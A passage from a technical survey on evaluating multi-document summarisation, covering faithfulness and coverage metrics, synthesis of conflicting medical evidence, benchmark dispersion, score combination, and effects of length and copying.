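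Six systems are too few to show that ROUGE reliably gives worse summaries higher scores. The results for individual summaries are stronger evidence that ROUGE measures the wrong thing. Its correlation with human judgements of direction was 0.007, and BERTScore's was 0.036. The one clear success was a new metric that checks whether a summary names the same patients, treatments and outcomes as the reference. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.358 for those details, but only 0.033 for direction.

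Stock phrases may help explain why overlap scores don't detect wrong conclusions. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries, and the repeated phrases included "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". A system that repeats such phrases can match much of a reference summary's wording whatever the studies found.

Wang and colleagues compared summaries with references, so they didn't measure faithfulness to the studies or test source-based checkers. *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) provides some evidence on both. When GPT-4 judged summaries against the abstracts, its scores correlated with human judgements at 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factuality. Several metrics designed to measure factuality correlated only weakly with human judgements.

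### Changing the balance of the studies

If a model really combines its sources, its conclusion should change when the balance of evidence changes. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested this on film reviews and Cochrane reviews. They treat the correct conclusion as a weighted average of the sources:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j z_j$$

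Here z<sub>j</sub> is the sentiment of one film review or the effect in one trial, α<sub>j</sub> is its weight, and n is the number of sources.

For films with mixed reviews, researchers removed between 10% and 100% of the positive reviews, then did the same with the negative ones. The sentiment of the models' summaries generally changed less than that of the remaining reviews. The summaries tended to switch between praise and criticism without reflecting smaller shifts in the reviews.

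For medicine, they took 139 Cochrane reviews with conflicting evidence and removed studies until the combined result should have changed from a significant effect to none, or the reverse. They then used a classifier to check whether each new summary reported a significant effect. For films, the table gives R², which measures how closely the summary's sentiment followed the expected sentiment. For medicine, it gives macro F1, which averages the scores for "significant" and "not significant" so that a model can't do well by always giving the more common answer.

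| Writer | Films, original | Films, after removal | Medicine, original | Medicine, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 | 0.628 | 0.511 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 | 0.526 | 0.533 |
| Pegasus | 0.530 | 0.499 | 0.568 | 0.452 |
| People | 0.697 | – | 0.577 | – |

GPT-4 did best on the original sets, but its film score fell far more than the other models' did. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the original summaries. The prompt included each film's title, so GPT-4 could also have relied on the film's reputation. That would be unfaithful, but the original sets couldn't reveal it because the reputation and the reviews agreed.

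The medical results are less certain. The classifier correctly classified only 68.6% of human-written summaries, and the altered sets came only from reviews with conflicting evidence, which were probably already harder. Changing the order of the studies could also reverse a model's conclusion, although GPT-4 was more consistent than most models.

They improved the results by having a model write several different summaries and keeping one that agreed with the majority of the studies. If none agreed, the system produced no summary. For LED, a model for long documents, this raised macro F1 on the medical reviews from 0.490 to 0.625, but left 35.5% of reviews without a summary. A majority vote would also give the wrong answer in the three-trial example above.

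### Current models on medical conflicts

Newer tests mostly ask for a short conclusion instead of a full summary because it is easier to score. For *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Polzak, Lozano and colleagues wrote 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Models read the original studies and chose from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. Models were more accurate when more of the individual studies agreed with the review, so they did worst where they most needed to weigh the evidence. Three models scored between 65.7% and 66.7% on a similar five-way test in *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026).

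Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. When the abstracts were compatible, GPT-6.1 Terra matched the reference conclusion 96% of the time and Gemini 3.6 Flash 92%. On 780 questions where the abstracts conflicted and study conditions didn't explain why, these figures fell to 19% and 34%, even though the prompt identified the conflict and told the models to choose the better-supported side. The other six models scored between 4% and 13%.

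Across the eight models, 69% of these failed answers gave no preferred conclusion. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error because they kept only questions where reviewers considered one side clearly better supported, for instance by a randomised trial. In Guan's test, however, reporting both sides was the correct response. An evaluator therefore has to decide in advance whether a summary should report a disagreement or resolve it.

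The low scores also don't mean the models misread the studies. An automatic diagnosis attributed only 1.5% of failures to misunderstanding the evidence, and 42% of Gemini's failed answers reached a different conclusion that at least one abstract supported. The researchers turned off GPT-6.1 Terra's reasoning and set Gemini's to minimal, so both models might do better with more reasoning.

A test with false sources separates faithfulness from medical accuracy. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested how well models could write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of several studies. With the correct abstracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 out of 5 for agreement with the published conclusions. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in every abstract, its score fell to 1.01, and the six other models did about as badly. Ha and colleagues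 call this a vulnerability because the models turned false evidence into coherent conclusions. Under the definition of faithfulness used so far, though, a summary that follows false abstracts is faithful but not factual. The abstracts contained no disagreement that could have alerted the models.

### How many documents a benchmark summary needs

Standard news benchmarks reveal little about this because their reference summaries often draw on only one or two documents. In *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022) examined nine MultiNews topics, each with four articles, for which people had matched each statement in the reference summary to the source articles. The best single article covered 70% of the summary's statements, and two articles covered 95%.

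They then automated the measurement for whole datasets. A program finds the document that covers the most statements, then adds the one that contributes the most new coverage, and so on. If cov<sub>k</sub> is the share of matched statements that the first k documents cover, the dispersion score is

$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{100}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-\text{cov}_k)$$

Here n is the number of documents. The formula divides by 10 for every dataset and multiplies by 100 to give a percentage scale. The nine topics would score at least 10 × (0.30 + 0.05), or 3.5.

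| Dataset | Documents per topic | Summary length in tokens | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCEP-10 | 10 | 28 | 0.1 |
| MultiNews | 2.8 | 218 | 1.8 |
| TAC 2008–2011 | 10 | 100 | 5.4 |
| DUC 2006–2007 | 25 | 250 | 16.5 |

WCEP-10 provides ten articles per topic, but one of them usually contains everything in the reference. A system could therefore score well on coverage by using that article alone. If another article gave a different death toll, the summary would omit that figure, and its coverage score would not fall because the reference omits the figure too.

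Wolhandler and colleagues also trained and tested the summariser PRIMERA on only the most useful document in each set. Compared with using every document, its ROUGE-2 score barely changed on MultiNews (19.4 to 19.5) and WCEP-10 (25.0 to 24.8), but fell from 8.7 to 7.0 on DUC. This shows that using the other documents barely improves a system's ROUGE score on MultiNews and WCEP-10. It doesn't show that reading one article is a practical strategy, because they chose the document using the reference summary, which a real system wouldn't have.

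The dispersion score doesn't work on medical reviews. For example, the program that matched statements didn't recognise "QT" as an abbreviation of "quadriceps tendon". It also looked for a single source statement behind each summary statement, but a conclusion about conflicting trials may follow only from all of them together.

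## Reporting and combining the two scores

Evaluators who want to rank systems often merge faithfulness and coverage into one number, but the merged number doesn't show whether a summary makes unsupported claims or omits key ones. Summary C in the ferry example makes three claims, all supported and all key. Summary E makes more claims: "A ferry with 84 people aboard ran aground in fog off Kelsey Point on Monday after losing its steering. Passengers went to hospital and one died. Northline has suspended the route and promised refunds. The captain has resigned, and inspectors have opened an investigation."

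Summary E makes ten claims. The articles support six of them, and those six cover all five content units. Three other claims, about fog, refunds and a resignation, have no support in the articles. The remaining claim, about a death, contradicts them.

| | Summary C | Summary E |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (F) | 3/3 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Coverage (C) | 3/5 = 0.6 | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| Harmonic mean, 2FC/(F + C) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
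| Product, FC | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Faithfulness of at least 0.95 | yes | no |

One summary leaves out the loss of steering and the suspended route, while the other reports four things that no article supports, including a death. The harmonic mean and the product are symmetric in the two scores, so they can't be used to tell these summaries apart.

The harmonic mean and the product can also rank systems differently. GPT-4 scored about 0.96 for faithfulness and 0.37 for coverage on DiverseSumm. A hypothetical system with 0.60 and 0.56 would beat it on the harmonic mean (0.58 to 0.53) but lose on the product (0.34 to 0.36). The harmonic mean favours balance between the two scores more strongly. It suits a rough ranking in which inventions and omissions matter about equally, and RAGTIME uses it for its combined F1.

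Multiplying scores makes most sense when a single content unit has to meet two conditions. *Summary of a Haystack* does this by multiplying coverage by citation quality for each insight. *LOOMSUM* has a similar score, grounded claim coverage, which gives high credit for a reference claim only if the summary includes it and the source supports it. Such scores measure a stricter kind of coverage. Summary E would do very well on grounded claim coverage, because its four invented claims match nothing in the reference and so don't lower the score.

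An evaluator can set a minimum faithfulness score, reject systems that fall below it, and rank the rest by coverage. This method suits uses where a false statement does more harm than a missing one, such as medical summaries. The minimum has to allow for the checker's errors. With the 12% error rate used earlier for LLM judges, a minimum of 0.95 would reject a system whose true faithfulness was 0.96.

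Some developers use a weighted sum instead. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) scores candidate sentences this way, after normalising each score within the pool for one summary. That is reasonable for choosing between sentences in the same pool, but the normalised scores wouldn't be comparable across topics, because a poor sentence could score high if the others in its pool were worse.

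### Averaging over topics

With more than one topic, an evaluator can calculate F1 (the harmonic mean) for each topic and average the results, or average the two scores first and calculate one F1 at the end. In this invented example, the choice reverses the ranking:

| | Topic 1 (F, C) | Topic 2 (F, C) | Average of the F1 scores | F1 of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
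| System Y | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

System X scores poorly on faithfulness or coverage on every topic, but averaging each score across topics hides this. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found that researchers averaging over classes in classification tasks used the same name for both the average of the F1 scores and the F1 of the averages. They proved that the F1 of the averages is never lower than the average of the F1 scores, and that the gap can approach 0.5. The same algebra applies when averaging over topics. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, or at least stating which formula was used.

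The difference between the average of F1 scores and the F1 of average precision and recall is easy to miss in published tables. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, measured the factual precision and recall of long answers by six language models. For biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, they report an average precision of 8.0%, an average recall of 5.0% and an F1 of 4.0%, lower than both. The F1 of the two averages would be 6.2%. The table is consistent because they calculated F1 for each prompt and then averaged the results, but a reader who tried to recalculate F1 from the other two columns would suspect a mistake.

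### Length

Longer summaries have room for more content units. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 summarisers on 500 news articles and reported coverage with and without a penalty for exceeding the length of the reference. The last column instead divides the paper's coverage figures by the square root of the summary length, as *SCURank* (2026) does with its own content score.

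| System | Average words | Coverage | With length penalty | Coverage ÷ √length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSum | 77.6 | 44.5% | 34.9% | 5.05 |
| MatchSum | 75.0 | 42.5% | 33.7% | 4.91 |
| GLOBAL | 55.5 | 36.4% | 34.1% | 4.89 |

The penalty cuts GSum's lead over GLOBAL from 8.1 points to 0.8. MatchSum falls behind GLOBAL under one adjustment but stays narrowly ahead under the other. Neither adjustment is obviously right, so it is safest to report unadjusted coverage beside the average length. Liu and colleagues also recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

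Length also affects overall human ratings. In the same study, raters scored the 12 systems once after reading the articles and once without seeing them. The two sets of system averages had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, and correlations of 0.88 and 0.83 with length. The raters apparently liked longer summaries regardless of what the articles contained.

Longer summaries are also likely to contain more false claims. Even at a constant error rate, doubling the number of claims doubles the expected number of false ones, and the rate itself may rise. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) split long summaries into fifths and scored each part with an entailment model. For Wikipedia texts of about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last, but Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline. All four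 models they tested are small or old, and current ones may behave differently.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies without source documents and varied only the requested length. The share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the word count, the longer biographies contain almost nine times as many false ones. The researchers conclude that the model was running out of facts it could reproduce reliably. Early mistakes were not the main cause, because inserting an error into the first sentence barely changed the accuracy of the rest. A summariser takes its facts from the source documents, so the researchers' explanation may not apply to it.

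Reporting a system's claims per expected fact can help show whether it gained coverage by writing more. On one of the three question sets used by Jafari and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims per expected fact and GPT-4o-mini made 5.2. Gemini's recall was only slightly higher (44.4% vs. 42.6%), while its precision was ten percentage points lower (28.6% vs. 38.6%).

### Copying

A system can also raise its faithfulness score by copying more of the source, without getting better at writing new sentences. Ladhak and colleagues control for this by comparing systems at the same level of copying. They use the four versions of the BART summariser mentioned earlier, each trained on more extractive examples than the last. They plot each version's faithfulness against the share of copied words in its output to get a control curve. A new system's "effective faithfulness" is its score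 minus the curve's value at the same share of copied words.

The table applies this to their headline-writing results, estimating the control with straight lines between the four versions. Loss Truncation ignores training examples to which the model assigns very low probability, and the DAE method ignores words that a factuality checker rejects. Their own system, the selector, takes the outputs of the four versions, keeps those that a trained classifier accepts as faithful, and picks the one with the least copying.

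| System | Copied words | Faithfulness | Control at the same level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation scores almost four points higher than ordinary training, but a plain model that copied as much would have scored at least as high. The selector gains less than one point over ordinary training while copying far fewer words. With 200 summaries per system, differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

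The control also has a weakness. Words that don't appear in an article may be inventions rather than paraphrases, so the training examples with more copying probably also had more faithful references. Some of the apparent benefit of copying in the curve may therefore come from cleaner training data.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoid this problem by varying how much a single trained model copies, penalising or rewarding long copied passages as it writes. They tested this with BART on sets of news articles from MultiNews. As the measured share of new wording rose from 27% to 76%, the share of sampled sentences that people judged faithful fell from 82% to 54%. At 50% new wording, faithfulness estimated from trend lines was 69% for the MultiNews model and 84% for a version trained and tested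 on single articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

They also propose a merged score that gives faithfulness twice the weight of new wording. On the single articles, this score rose from 66.7 to 74.7 when they pushed the model to copy less. The share of unfaithful sentences also grew, from 9% to 23%, so a reader who saw only the merged score would see an improvement and miss the loss of faithfulness.

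### Comparing systems along a frontier

Most systems can trade some faithfulness for coverage, so a single pair of scores describes a system at only one setting. Plotting both scores at many settings produces a curve, or frontier. One system is clearly better than another where its curve lies above the other's.

Guan did this for CAMS, the summariser that merges equivalent claims from different articles. CAMS scores each group of claims for importance and support, minus a penalty for similarity to the groups it has already chosen. It keeps adding the highest-scoring remaining group until none scores above a threshold. A higher threshold admits fewer claims, which raises faithfulness and lowers coverage. Guan varied this threshold and, for the main baselines, varied output length for the model that writes and cites in one step and the number of selected source passages for Attribute First.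 Guan measured faithfulness with AlignScore and coverage with an LLM judge.

On MultiNews, the CAMS curve was above both baselines at every coverage level that all three systems reached. Its lead over Attribute First was about 0.10 at a coverage of 0.68 and narrowed to 0.07 below 0.5, where any system can stay faithful by writing a few well-supported sentences. Neither baseline reached a coverage above 0.68, so Guan claims no advantage beyond that point.

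CAMS's lead over Attribute First seems to come mostly from a final check, which repairs or deletes sentences that their cited passages don't support. At the default settings, CAMS had an AlignScore of 0.91 with the check and 0.86 without it, while Attribute First had 0.85. Guan argues that the check doesn't explain the lead, but removing it eliminates 0.05 of the 0.06 difference. Human judgements show the same pattern, with 89% of claims fully supported for CAMS with the check, 83% without it, and 82% for Attribute First. The improvement is therefore real, but choosing claims before writing accounts for little of it.

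Adding the same check to the baselines did not close the gap, and it cost them coverage:

| System | FActScore before and after | Coverage before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One-step model | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.66 → 0.49 |
| Attribute First | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.58 → 0.53 |

Deleting a sentence also deletes any key facts in it, much as Belem and colleagues lost expected points when they removed bullet points from finished summaries. The one-step model's harmonic mean fell from 0.70 to 0.60, but the same change would have let the system pass a rule requiring a FActScore of 0.78, which it had previously failed.

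### Weighting claims by importance

An ordinary faithfulness score counts an invented death and a wrong departure time equally. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, propose having a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and then reporting precision for the vital claims alone:

$$\text{vital precision} = \frac{\text{supported vital claims}}{\text{all vital claims in the response}}$$

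To test this, they had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries and then make two altered versions of each answer, one omitting the most important fact and one falsifying it. The table shows the results for questions with a single correct answer. Recall uses a separate list of nuggets drawn from source documents.

| Score | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
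| Precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital nuggets | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Vital precision fell by 24 points when the key fact was wrong but by less than one point when it was missing. The metric takes importance into account but doesn't measure omission, so an evaluator still needs a coverage score. Summary A from the ferry example leaves out most of the story but would have perfect vital precision because its claim about the grounding is true.

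The benefit is smaller for open-ended requests, which are closer to summarisation. In answers to these requests, a false key fact lowered vital precision from 82.7% to 75.4%, not much more than the fall in ordinary precision from 83.6% to 78.8%. Each answer had about 11 vital claims, so one error had less effect on vital precision.

Graded weights can make the faithfulness score depend partly on which facts a summary includes. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights claims in both precision and recall with a pyramid of important facts. If a summary has one true claim with a weight of 4 and one invented claim with a weight of 1, its weighted precision is 4/5, or 0.80. Adding a true key fact with a weight of 3 raises this to 7/8, or 0.88, while adding a true detail with a weight of 1 raises it only to 5/6, or 0.83. Invented claims are also hard to weight this way, because they may match nothing in the pyramid.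 If unmatched claims had a weight of zero, an invented death would not lower the summary's precision.

Jafari and colleagues keep the measures separate by weighting only recall, so precision remains the share of claims that are supported. An evaluator who wants to show how serious the unsupported claims are can report vital precision beside ordinary precision, along with the rule for deciding what is vital. Wanner and colleagues leave open where graded weights should come from.

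### Details that make scores comparable

Two studies can report the same faithfulness or coverage score and mean different things by it. A reader can compare them only if both give these details:

- **Sources:** the number of documents per topic, their order, any truncation, and whether summaries may add outside facts.
- **Faithfulness:** how the evaluators split claims, the average number per summary, and whether one document must support a claim alone or several can do so together.
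- **Coverage:** who or what wrote the content units, how many there are, and the rules for weights and partial matches.
- **Checker:** the exact model version, prompt and threshold, with its error rates on supported and unsupported claims and on included and missing units.
- **Output:** the length limit, the average length and the share of copied words.
- **Combination:** both separate scores, the formula for any merged score, and whether the evaluators averaged before or after applying it.
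- **Uncertainty:** the number of topics and a confidence interval for each difference between systems.

Guan reports much of this for CAMS, including the model version, the dates of the calls, every threshold and the number of topics used for each result. Guan computes the intervals by resampling whole topics 1,000 times, which keeps all the claims about one event together.

Many studies use too few topics to reliably detect small differences between systems. Liu and colleagues found that human evaluations typically used 50 to 100 examples. When two systems differed by one or two points of ROUGE-1 recall, an evaluation with 100 examples had about a 20% chance of detecting a significant difference in coverage, and one with 500 examples had about a 50% chance.
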